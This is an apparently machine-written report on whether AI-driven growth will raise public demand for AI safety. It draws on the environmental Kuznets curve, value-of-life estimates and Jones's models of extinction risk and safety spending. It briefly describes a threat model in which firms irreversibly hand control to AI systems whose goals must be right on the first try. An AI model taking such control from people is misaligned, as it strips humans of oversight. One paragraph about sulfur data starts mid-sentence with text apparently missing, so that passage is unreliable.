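# Will AI-driven wealth raise public demand for AI safety, or outrun it?

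## The idea that growth creates its own demand for safety

Economists have argued for decades that growth first creates harms and later provides the money to remove them. A poor country builds smoky factories because it needs what they make. Once its people are comfortable, they also want clean air and can afford filters and inspectors. The same reasoning leads to a hopeful forecast for artificial intelligence (AI). In this forecast, AI makes people much richer, richer people value staying alive more, and the public therefore comes to demand AI safety, meaning the research, testing and regulation that aim to stop AI systems from doing serious harm.

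The forecast matters for deciding how fast to develop AI. If wealth brings safety, slowing AI down also delays that safety, but hurrying could be disastrous if the danger arrives before the wealth has had its effect.

### From inequality to smog

The argument is modeled on a conjecture about income inequality. Kuznets (1955), in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality*, asked whether incomes become more or less equal as a country develops. He had rough figures for three countries. In the United States, the share of income going to the richest 5 percent of families fell from 31 percent in 1929 to about 20 percent after the Second World War. In the United Kingdom, the same share fell from 46 percent in 1880 to 24 percent in 1947. The German figures were less clear.

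The fall in inequality puzzled Kuznets because two forces should have increased it. The rich did nearly all the saving, so property should have become more concentrated. And people were leaving farms, where incomes were low but fairly even, for cities, where they were higher but much less even. Kuznets illustrated the effect of this migration with invented numbers, in which city people earn twice what farmers earn. With 80 percent of the population on the land, the gap between the income shares of the top and bottom fifths is about 28 percentage points. It widens to 36 points when half the people live in cities, and is still near 34 when only a fifth remain on the land. The poorest fifth's share of income falls throughout. The real figures showed no such fall, so something had to be raising the incomes of the urban poor.

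Part of his answer was political. He thought that poorer city dwellers in democracies gained power and used it to get laws that protected them from the worst of industrialization. He conjectured a "long swing" in which inequality widens early in industrialization, levels off and then narrows, forming an upside-down U when plotted against income. He thought English inequality widened from about 1780 to 1850 and began to narrow only in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. He called the paper "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation". He also doubted that poor countries would simply repeat the pattern, because the strain of widening inequality might break their political systems before the narrowing began.

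Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, economists at Princeton, applied the same curve to pollution in 1991, while the United States, Canada and Mexico were negotiating the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) recounts that environmentalists feared growth from the agreement would pollute Mexico's air and water. Grossman and Krueger compared air pollution in cities around the world with income per person and found that several pollutants peaked at roughly the income Mexico had already reached, which suggested that further growth would make Mexico cleaner. *The Environment* (1992), an article in Reason magazine, presented the result as good news for both free traders and environmentalists, and added that some of Mexico's dirtiest industries might move north, where enforcement was stricter.

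Economists now use the name "environmental Kuznets curve" for the general hypothesis that a pollutant first rises and then falls as income per person grows. The income at which it starts to fall is the turning point. In a wider study, *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Grossman and Krueger (1995) put most turning points below $8,000 per person. They called the relationship they estimated "reduced-form", meaning that it shows how pollution changes with income but not why.

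The curve became policy advice despite that gap. The World Bank's *World Development Report 1992* said that as incomes rise, people want a better environment and have more money to pay for it. Wilfred Beckerman, an Oxford economist, went further that year. In a passage that Stern quotes, he wrote that for most countries the best and "probably the only" way to a decent environment "is to become rich". His article, *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1992), gave a humane reason for putting growth first. Bad water, missing sewers and city smoke were already hurting people in poor countries, and he thought their losses should come before the interests of future generations.

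The World Bank's claim was more qualified than the slogan. It expected the damage from growth to prevail wherever people had no incentive to use scarce resources sparingly, and it insisted that strong institutions were needed. It also reported two exceptions, municipal waste and carbon dioxide, which kept rising with income. Cutting them was expensive, and most of the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide would go to other countries. Most of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe that crossed borders would also go to other countries.

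Beckerman's own evidence also weakens his advice. In a second paper, *Economic development and the environment* (1992), he noted that rich countries took effective measures against urban air pollution only after it had become almost intolerable in many cities. A society can recover from such a delay if the harm is reversible, as with smoke, which clears when people stop burning coal. According to Stern, the economist Kenneth Arrow and several colleagues objected in 1995 that growing first and cleaning up later assumes the damage will be reversible and not severe enough to halt growth.

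### The hopeful version for AI

Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, later extended the idea from pollution to human survival. In his model, the risk of a catastrophe that ends human civilization also rises and then falls as society gets richer. He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it has technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to be willing to spend what safety requires. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an essay on the value of research, calls the expected shift in priorities a "pivot to safety". People who already have plenty gain little from consuming more, so they give up some consumption for a better chance of living to enjoy the rest.

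Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in a later paper also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, gave two reasons why faster technological progress might lower the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. Society would spend less time at each risky level of technology, and it would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on protection. A newsletter article about their work, *AI acceleration*, summarized the idea as "Why faster may be safer". In the 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner concluded that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may well be high.

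The claim depends on the distinction between the hazard rate and cumulative risk. The hazard rate is the chance per year that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over time. If the cumulative risk is M, the probability of ever suffering the catastrophe is 1 − exp(−M).

Suppose a slow-growing society faces a hazard of 1 percent a year for 50 years, after which it has made itself safe. Its cumulative risk, the sum of the yearly hazards, is 0.5, which gives a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. A faster-growing society faces 2 percent a year but reaches safety in 20 years, so its cumulative risk is 0.4 and its chance of catastrophe is lower, at 33 percent. If faster growth raised the hazard to 4 percent a year instead, the cumulative risk would be 0.8 and the chance of catastrophe about 55 percent. Faster growth is therefore safer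 only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly hazard. If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, however low, the cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

### The opposite fear

Factories also produced both wealth and smoke, so a shared source of wealth and harm is not new. The new fear is that AI may cause irreversible harm without decades of visible damage, like smog, to warn people first.

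Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. Human labor would no longer limit output, so growth could approach the pace at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year, assuming that energy and other hardware do not run short. Firms would also have a strong incentive to hand decisions over to AI, because those that waited for slower human decisions would lose market share to those that didn't. Growiec and Prettner expect that transfer of control to be irreversible. People would therefore have to give the AI goals compatible with human flourishing beforehand and succeed on the first critical try, whereas cities had many chances to reduce coal smoke.

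On this account, the AI that makes people rich enough to want safety may also take away their power to act on that wish. It is also not clear that more wealth would help. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a benevolent decision-maker would already pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and they judge actual spending on AI safety far too low. If they are right, spending more on safety is already worthwhile at today's incomes, which suggests that something other than a lack of wealth is preventing it.

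In a 2019 online discussion of Aschenbrenner's model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that fear of falling behind rivals or being conquered can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however high consumption gets. Harris (2023), summarizing work by the philosopher David Thorstad, relays the further worry that the gravest risks come from technology itself and not from how much people consume. If so, a society's willingness to consume less would not make it safer.

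The optimists accept more of this than the slogan "faster is safer" suggests. Aschenbrenner conceded that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy while safety research yields less and less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also made exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds to the risk. The two sides largely agree on the conditions under which growth would fail to protect anyone, but they disagree about whether AI meets those conditions.

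### Five links

The hope is a chain of separate claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

1. The public receives the wealth. Averages can deceive here. The World Bank's 1992 report implied that several kinds of damage would soon fall because the world's average income was near their turning points. Stern points out that most people earn less than the average, so the typical person was much further from the turn. AI profits that went mostly to a few owners would raise the average in the same misleading way.

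2. Richer people value safety more. The measure is willingness to pay, the most consumption a person or society would give up for a stated reduction in risk or harm. Its income elasticity is the percentage by which it changes when income rises by 1 percent. Suppose a household earns 50,000 dollars and would pay 500 for some protection, and its income then doubles. With an elasticity of 1 it would pay 1,000, the same share of its income as before. With an elasticity of 1.5 it would pay about 1,400, a larger share, and with 0.5 only about 700.

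3. That becomes political demand, and the demand becomes rules. Nobody can buy a private portion of protection from extinction, so the money has to work through politics. Even in Kuznets's account wealth did not narrow inequality unaided; it mattered that poorer people had gained political power.

4. The rules reduce harm. A law can miss its target or go unenforced. It can also move the problem, as Beckerman noted of enterprises that shift their dirtier work to countries with laxer controls.

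5. All this happens in time. Between the appearance of a harm, or of the wealth to deal with it, and the protection that follows, there is a response lag. The other four claims could all be true and the protection still come too late.

The theoretical work on extinction covers much of the chain from growth to safety only briefly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write of the willingness to pay of a "planner", an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for all of society. Unlike a planner, a real public needs a share of the profits, an election and a regulator, each of which takes time.

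How much time they have depends on how fast the economy grows. From here on, this report uses three growth rates as reference points. Two percent a year is roughly the long-run growth of income per person in rich countries. Ten percent is about how fast China's economy grew in its fastest decades. Thirty percent is the top of the range that Growiec and Prettner consider for an economy run by AI. The table adds two assumptions, made up for convenience: people must become four times richer before they will pay for adequate protection, and building it then takes ten years at any rate of growth.

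| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years until income quadruples | Years until protection is in place | Growth of the economy during the ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 70 | 80 | 1.2-fold |
| 10 percent | 7.3 years | 14.5 | 24.5 | 2.6-fold |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 5.3 | 15.3 | 13.8-fold |

Raising growth from 2 to 10 percent brings protection forward by more than 55 years, which strongly supports the optimists. Raising it from 10 to 30 percent brings protection forward by only nine more years, because by then most of the wait is the time it takes to build the protection, which growth doesn't shorten. During that time, at 30 percent growth, the economy and any danger that grows in step with it become almost fourteen times larger.

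## Why richer people pay more to stay alive

The table was based on the assumption that people will pay for protection once they are rich enough. The reason to expect this is that as people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. This is called the wealth effect, and a standard formula shows how strong it should be.

### The wealth effect step by step

Let C be a person's consumption in a year. Economists often describe how well off it makes her with the utility function

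u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1−γ).

γ (gamma), the curvature of utility, is how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as consumption rises. When γ is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, the natural logarithm of C.

The formula gives zero when consumption, C, is 1. If death also counts as zero, one unit is the level of consumption at which life is only just worth living.

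An extra unit of consumption adds C^(−γ) to utility. When γ is 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the worth of the next unit to a quarter of what it was. Meanwhile u(C), the worth of being alive for the year, has gone up. Dividing u(C) by C^(−γ) gives the amount of consumption that matters as much to her as the year of life. Dividing by C as well expresses that amount in years of consumption:

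v(C) = (C^(γ−1) − 1) / (γ−1).

When γ is 2, this equals C − 1, so the value of a year of life rises steeply as she gets richer. When γ is 1, it equals the logarithm of C, which rises slowly.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones valued a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times a year's consumption of $40,000. The table starts from that ratio and uses the formula to calculate what happens when consumption doubles and then doubles again.

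| Consumption per year | Value of a year of life if γ = 1 | Value of a year of life if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 6 years' consumption ($240,000) | 6 years' consumption ($240,000) |
| $80,000 | 6.7 years' consumption ($535,000) | 13 years' consumption ($1.04 million) |
| $160,000 | 7.4 years' consumption ($1.18 million) | 27 years' consumption ($4.32 million) |

At $40,000 she would give up roughly 6 percent of her consumption to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing the year. At $160,000 she would give up about 7 percent if γ is 1 and 27 percent if γ is 2. The income elasticity of the dollar value is γ + 1/v, which at today's consumption is about 1.2 for γ = 1 and 2.2 for γ = 2. Both exceed one, so the theory predicts that people will spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer.

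Robert Hall and Jones used the same reasoning in 2007 to explain why health spending has risen. A third car adds less to a person's life than the first did, but an extra year of life still gives her a whole year to enjoy everything she owns.

The argument has a weak point, which is that the curve describes a person facing a fixed list of goods. Philip Trammell, a co-author of the optimistic growth model, raises this objection in *Utility Growth and the VSL*. Someone with unlimited quantities of everything on sale in London in 1500 would probably be worse off than someone with a large enough supply of what London sells now. New products give people more reasons to want money, so an extra dollar may not lose its value as fast as the formula suggests. If new goods, which AI could produce in great numbers, raised the value of an extra dollar by a larger factor than they raised the value of being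 alive, willingness to pay for safety would fall as people grew richer. Trammell accepts that growth has tended to increase concern for safety so far, but he denies that it must continue to do so.

### What people have actually paid

Economists usually measure the demand for safety by the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If someone would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Much of the evidence comes from wages, because employers generally have to pay more to fill a dangerous job than a safe one that needs the same skills.

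Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, compared men's wages with fatal accident rates across American industries in five census years. They found that the value of a statistical life rose from about $1 million in 1940 to between $4 million and $5 million in 1980, in 1990 dollars. This implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 with respect to national income per person. Jobs also became much safer over the period, which might have made workers less willing to pay for further safety. But the extra pay for a given risk still rose, which strongly suggests that demand for safety grew.

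The size of the elasticity is much less certain. The estimate rests on five dates, and the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs depends on which jobs are open to them as well as how much they would give up for safety. In *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022) studied Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, when their estimate of the value of a statistical life rose fivefold while household earnings rose by only 60 percent. The raw trend implies an elasticity between about two and five, depending on the measure of income. After they corrected for workers' choice of jobs, the elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They think the same bias could affect Costa and Kahn's figure.

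Comparisons across countries also give lower numbers. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) pooled 953 estimates from 68 wage studies and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 in the United States and about 1.1 elsewhere. The elasticity was about 2.6 near the bottom of the range of values and 0.35 near the top, which suggests that it falls as people get richer. This evidence is indirect because India and Pakistan were the only countries in the sample that weren't rich. Surveys that ask people what they would pay show a similar pattern. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) estimated an elasticity of about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in affluent ones.

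Willingness to pay for nature also seems to rise more slowly than income. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) collected 396 surveys of what people would pay for ecosystem services, which are benefits from nature such as clean water. Its central estimate of the income elasticity is 0.6, with a likely range of 0.5 to 0.7. The estimates for all types of service were below one, ranging from about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment to about 0.9 for the spiritual and religious value of nature.

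The last column below applies each elasticity to the fourfold rise in income assumed in the introduction. A figure of 0.5 means people would spend half as large a share of their income on safety or nature as before.

| Evidence | Income elasticity | Share of income after income quadruples, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and Kahn, United States over time | 1.5 to 1.7 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, Taiwan, corrected | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
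| Viscusi and Masterman, outside the United States | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Viscusi and Masterman, United States | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Masterman and Viscusi, affluent countries | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Drupp and colleagues, ecosystem services | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Every estimate is positive, so richer people pay more dollars for safety, but most of the evidence from rich countries suggests that they don't pay a larger share of their income. Costa and Kahn's study deserves some extra weight because it follows a whole rich country through decades of growth, which is closer to what AI might bring than a comparison between countries. But over those decades Americans also came to live longer and have more pleasant retirements, which gave young workers more to lose, apart from their higher incomes. For an already rich country, an elasticity somewhat below one looks like the better guess.

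### Concern in hard times

Growth can also be uneven or frightening, and people may respond more to how secure they feel than to their income. According to *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change*, concern about the climate has risen and fallen with the business cycle, while a society's wealth and a person's own income have had less effect, at least in most developed countries. The proposed explanation is that people who fear for their livelihoods play down other problems to put the economy first.

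The evidence that economic insecurity weakens support for climate policy is mixed. Among about a thousand Americans who answered the same questions in 2008 and 2011, those whose own finances or local economies had suffered showed little sign of losing interest in climate policy. Belief in climate change fell mainly where political leaders were sending different messages. If insecurity does matter, an AI boom could have some of the political effects of a recession. Average income might rise sharply while many people worried about losing their jobs, and those people would not feel rich enough to put safety first.

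### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones used the value of life to work out how long a planner should use an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everybody. Another year of use makes people 10 percent richer but takes away, on average, 1 percent of the value of being alive. The planner should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. That ratio starts at six, so the answer depends on how much growth it takes to reach ten.

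When the planner stops depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1, the planner stops only after consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up by 57 percent and the cumulative chance of extinction is 4 percent. If the danger is 2 percent a year, the planner never starts, because the value of life is already too high.

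Under the same rule, higher incomes reduce the risk worth running, while faster growth increases it. The highest yearly risk worth running is the growth rate divided by v. At today's American incomes, that is 0.3 percent for growth of 2 percent a year, 1.7 percent for growth of 10 percent, and 5 percent for growth of 30 percent. Once incomes have quadrupled, with γ at 2, the limits drop to 0.07, 0.4 and 1.1 percent. The planner is then far more cautious, but would still accept more than three times as much risk for 30 percent growth as for 2 percent growth at today's incomes.

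Jones also considered a single gamble in which humanity either dies out at once or survives with faster growth forever. With γ just above 1, a planner would accept up to a 35 percent chance of extinction to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The limit falls to 4.9 percent with γ at 2 and to 1.9 percent with γ at 3.

Even infinite consumption hardly changes the last two figures. When γ is 2, utility is 1 − 1/C, which never exceeds 1. A person who values a year of life at six years of consumption has C = 7, so she already has six sevenths of the maximum utility. To gain the remaining seventh, a planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, or about 14 percent. Jones lowers this limit to 7.1 percent because ordinary growth would deliver part of the gain anyway.

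Medical progress changes the result much more. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9 percent to 29 percent if the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. Extra years of life do not lose their value as extra goods do, so they can compensate for a much larger danger. This complicates the hopeful forecast, because a public that has come to prize survival will want both protection from AI and the cures that AI might discover, and it may not be willing to wait for the cures.

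There are two reasons not to take the exact percentages too seriously. The first is that Jones's planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. The second is the value of γ. Hammitt and colleagues note that in conventional theory the income elasticity of the value of life must be larger than γ, so a γ of 2 requires an elasticity above 2. Estimates for rich countries are mostly below 1. Taken literally, they imply a γ below 1, at which Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, as most people surely would. The theoretical rule can fail, for example when workers are free to vary their hours. Still, the wage data don't support the strong wealth effect that makes Jones's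 planner cautious.

### How much should society spend on safety?

In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks what reducing the danger is worth. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. The sum isn't absurd, because the money would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 of them. Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

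Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, Americans cut back their activity and gave up nearly 4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. Jones argues only that people have already made a sacrifice of this size to avoid a danger of this kind, not that 4 percent was the right amount to lose.

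Willingness to pay for safety justifies spending only if the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which no amount of money could remove. He also assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. Under those assumptions, in the January 2025 draft, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. If the risk is instead 0.5 percent, the figure falls to 8.3 percent. Both figures count only people alive today. If the planner also cares about a future population the size of the present one, the baseline figure rises to 29.5 percent.

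Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different combinations. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of the runs. But in a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In the published version, he concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the cases he considered.

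Actual spending on AI safety appears to be far below Jones's cautious figure of 1 percent of American GDP, or about $290 billion. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post, gives a worldwide total of just over $100 million for 2024. (Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, is a factor of 1,000.) Jones's figure is roughly 2,900 times that total. The total is poor evidence, because the post cites no source for it and any such number depends on what one counts as safety work inside AI companies. But even if the true total were $5 billion, 50 times the reported one, it would be less than 2 percent of Jones's figure for the United States alone.

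A commenter on the post objected that the best global health charities can save a life for about $5,000, so $10 million would save about 2,000 people elsewhere. That is a good reason to doubt that AI safety is the best use of the money, but it does not explain the gap, because governments routinely approve safety rules based on the $10 million figure without asking whether the money would save more lives abroad.

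### If people can already afford it

If Jones is even roughly right, Americans are already rich enough to justify paying thousands of times more than the whole world seems to spend. Like Growiec and Prettner's calculation, this suggests that a lack of wealth isn't the main obstacle. One obstacle Jones suggests is that AI companies impose risks on everyone else without having to pay for them. Another may be disbelief in the risk. With the rest of his baseline unchanged, spending nothing is the best policy for anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about a third of 1 percent, and people who have never thought about the question may well put it lower.

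Further wealth would still raise the amount worth spending, and could partly offset people's doubts about the risk. If a year of life were worth 27 years of consumption, as in the γ = 2 column of the first table, spending would be worthwhile even against a risk of less than 0.1 percent. People who thought disaster very unlikely would then have a reason to pay for protection, much as they insure their houses against fire.

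But wealth would have to raise spending on AI safety a great deal to bring it to a justifiable level. Suppose that spending starts at $100 million and rises in line with people's willingness to pay. With the elasticity of 0.55 that Masterman and Viscusi found for affluent countries, a fourfold rise in income would take it to about $210 million. With γ at 2, a far stronger wealth effect than most of the evidence supports, it would reach $1.8 billion. The United States could justify spending about 160 times that amount at its present income.

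## Which pollutants fell as countries grew richer

People may be willing to pay for safety without ever getting it. Pollution is a good test because economists have decades of records on both incomes and damage. As countries grew richer, dirty water and city smoke generally became less common, while household waste and carbon dioxide emissions kept growing. Sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil that harms the lungs and causes acid rain, fell in most rich countries, but economists disagree about how much of that decline was due to wealth.

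### How economists look for the curve

Most studies of the environmental Kuznets curve estimate some version of one equation. For country i in year t, it is

ln E = α_i + δ_t + β₁ ln Y + β₂ (ln Y)² + ε.

E is either a pollutant's emissions per person or its concentration in air or water, and Y is income per person. The country effect, α, captures lasting differences between countries, such as whether they have coal. The year effect, δ, captures changes that happen everywhere at once, such as the spread of a cleaner kind of furnace. The change in δ from one year to the next is the time effect, which is the change in pollution that income growth does not explain. The last term, ε, is random error.

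In this equation, a 1 percent rise in income changes pollution by β₁ + 2β₂ ln Y percent. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, growth raises pollution in poor countries and lowers it in sufficiently rich ones. Pollution peaks where the effect is zero, so the turning point is

Y* = exp(−β₁ / 2β₂).

With made-up values of 4 for β₁ and −0.22 for β₂, a 1 percent rise in income raises pollution by 0.96 percent at an income of $1,000 and lowers it by 0.36 percent at $20,000. The turning point is about $8,900. But if β₂ is really −0.18, the turning point rises to about $67,000. A small error in estimating β₂ can move the peak from an income that many countries have passed to one that hardly any have reached.

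The equation also assumes that growth has the same effect in any two countries with the same income. The optimists need that assumption to predict what will happen in poor countries from the history of rich ones.

### The first estimates

Stern reports that Grossman and Krueger's 1991 study of city air found turning points at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000 for sulfur dioxide and fine smoke, while suspended particles (dust and soot) seemed to fall even at low incomes. Their 1995 paper, *Economic Growth and the Environment*, added measurements of oxygen, sewage bacteria and heavy metals in rivers. Most of these indicators also got worse at first and then improved.

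Nemat Shafik, whose research the World Bank relied on for its 1992 report, looked at ten indicators and found more varied results. Access to clean water and urban sanitation improved as incomes rose, without worsening first. Local air pollution peaked at incomes of $3,000 to $4,000. Deforestation had no relation to income. Municipal waste and carbon dioxide, the World Bank's two exceptions, kept rising. River quality got worse, which conflicts with Grossman and Krueger's findings.

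Thomas Selden and Daqing Song then studied national emissions instead of air pollution in cities. Their turning points, in 1990 dollars, were about $7,100 for carbon monoxide, $10,400 for sulfur dioxide, $12,300 for suspended particles and $13,400 for nitrogen oxides. Stern (2014), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve*, explains why emissions may peak later than concentrations. Factories and people crowd into a few cities early in development and later spread out, so the air in the most polluted places can improve while national emissions rise. That could weaken political demand for cutting emissions, since people are more likely to complain about their local air than about a national total.

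These studies relied heavily on data from rich countries. When Stern and Michael Common used sulfur data covering a wider range of incomes, they found a turning point above $100,000, far more than almost any country earned. For the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), it was only about $9,000. Estimates from rich countries are evidently a poor guide for other countries, including the poor ones Beckerman was advising to get rich first.

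A statistically significant curve may never turn in practice. In 2014, Gregory Chow and Jie Li claimed conclusive evidence of a curve for carbon dioxide. The bend in their curve had a t-statistic of −22.9, when anything beyond about −2 usually counts as significant. But Stern calculated that the average turning point in their sample was $378,000 per person. At any income a country is likely to have soon, their equation predicts that carbon emissions will rise with growth.

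### The curve under attack

*Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, 2002) revisited the air pollution data that Grossman and Krueger had used. The people who maintained the data had since corrected old readings, added new cities and years, and removed duplicates, which made up 92 of the 1,021 original readings for suspended particles and 76 of the 488 for smoke. Harbaugh and his co-authors could confidently match 485 old sulfur dioxide readings with new ones. The correlation between the old and new readings was only 0.75, although each pair was supposed to describe the same place in the same year.

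With the original data, they reproduced the sulfur peak at about $4,000. With the corrected data for the same cities and years, the peak moved to about $13,700, and pollution fell at low incomes before rising to that peak. Using all the available data moved the peak to about $20,100. The highest income in that dataset was about $18,100, so no country had reached the supposed turning point.

In an earlier version of the paper, Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2000) reported that most forms of the sulfur equation gave a U, the opposite of the expected shape. They didn't believe in the U either, because an economy that produces nothing should emit nothing, and concluded that they could say very little about how sulfur pollution depends on income. The results changed little when they averaged income over the previous ten years instead of three, which would give a richer public time to change its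 values and a government time to act on them.

from the full data, sulfur concentrations fell each year by about 3 percent of their average level, for reasons unrelated to income. What they undermined was the claim that a country's income tells us where it is on the curve.

A more general problem is that income and emissions both drift. Each year's level is roughly last year's plus some change, and neither series returns to a fixed average. Two drifting series can look related by accident, an error statisticians call spurious regression. In 2006, Verbeke and De Clercq generated large numbers of unrelated artificial series, tested them for an upside-down U, and found an "environmental Kuznets curve" in 40 percent of cases.

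Economists guard against such accidents by testing for cointegration, meaning that two drifting series keep returning to a stable relationship. Roger Perman and Stern applied these tests to sulfur emissions in 74 countries from 1960 to 1990. By standard tests, about half the countries had a stable relationship, but in many of them it did not have the predicted shape. Perman and Stern also strongly rejected a single curve for all countries, so a rich country's turning point is weak evidence of when a poor country's pollution will fall.

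### Comparing growth rates

Stern and his colleagues tried to avoid the problem of drift by comparing long-run growth rates. For each country, they related the average yearly growth of pollution over two to four decades to the growth of income. They let the effect of income growth vary with how rich the country was, and they accounted for the fact that pollution tends to grow more slowly where it starts high. The table gives their results for a country with average income.

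| Pollutant | Effect of 1 percent more income | Turning point (standard error) | Time effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +0.89 percent | $2.6 million ($9.2 million) | Near zero |
| Sulfur dioxide emissions | +0.85 percent | $101,000 ($178,000) | −1.0 percent |
| Greenhouse gases from energy and industry | +0.85 percent | None | −1.0 percent |
| Greenhouse gases from farming and land use | +0.45 percent | None | −1.5 percent |
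| Concentration of fine particles | Near zero | $7,000 ($5,400) | Near zero |

The standard errors on the turning points for carbon and sulfur are larger than the turning points themselves, so the exact figures mean little. But the data give no sign that growth starts to reduce emissions of either pollutant at any income countries have reached. When sulfur emissions did fall, the time effect had to outweigh the effect of growth.

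Fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs, are the only pollutant in the table that fits the original idea, but the effect of wealth on them is weak. At an income of $30,000, the estimates imply that 10 percent more income reduces fine particles by slightly less than 1 percent. If the pattern continued at higher incomes, quadrupling that income would reduce them by about 18 percent.

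Studying countries one at a time gives a more encouraging picture. Liddle and Messinis (2014), in *Revisiting sulfur Kuznets curves with endogenous breaks modeling*, examined 25 OECD countries from 1950 to 2005. They let the relationship between income and sulfur emissions change abruptly at whatever dates fitted best, rather than imposing a smooth curve. In 19 of the countries, emissions eventually fell as income grew. In five others, they judged that income and emissions had become disconnected. In New Zealand, the remaining country, sulfur emissions fell and then rose again in the 1990s as power stations burned more coal.

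The dates of these changes don't fit well with a theory based on income alone. Of the 21 changes to a falling relationship, 17 came between 1965 and 1978, a period of growing environmental concern and then of oil crises. If each country had changed when it reached a certain income, we would expect the dates to be more spread out. But South Korea and Portugal, the poorest of the countries in 1950, didn't change until 1992, as the theory would predict. Liddle and Messinis don't think their results contradict the worldwide studies. The countries they studied are an unusually successful group, and they see no reason to think that every country will develop equally effective institutions.

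Rich countries cut their sulfur emissions, most of them within a few years of one another, but nobody has found an income level at which countries in general start cutting them.

### Carbon dioxide, country by country and in total

Researchers have not agreed on a curve for carbon dioxide either. An older meta-analysis of 588 estimates, *Economic growth and environmental quality*, found that a study's data, methods and choice of pollutant all affected whether it detected a curve, and that the evidence did not support one for greenhouse gases. *Beyond the Inverted U-Shape* (2026) examined 69 countries from 1971 to 2014 and found no upside-down U in any income group. According to the paper, the usual equation, which includes only income and its square, is heavily biased towards finding one. When the equation allowed for a second turn, the pattern across all the countries looked more like an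 N, with emissions rising, falling and then rising again.

Yenihan, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Income*, did find a curve in data for 128 countries from 1990 to 2022, with a turning point of about $4,600. This is weaker support for the hypothesis than it may appear, because their equation holds energy use constant, and using more energy is one of the main ways growth raises emissions. The result is closer to a finding that richer countries emit less carbon per unit of energy. When they divided the countries by level of industrialization, they found consistent evidence for the curve mostly in the least industrialized group.

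Their review of earlier research also shows why counting studies for and against the curve can mislead. It lists Stern and Common's sulfur study among those that found an upside-down U. That is technically correct, but the study's curve starts to fall only at an income above $100,000.

Emissions data are easier to interpret than the regressions, as long as we separate national figures from the world total. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025), fossil carbon dioxide emissions from OECD countries peaked around 2005 and fell by about 1.5 percent a year between 2015 and 2024. The news site Refractor (2025) reported that 35 countries now emit less than they did a decade ago, even though their economies have grown.

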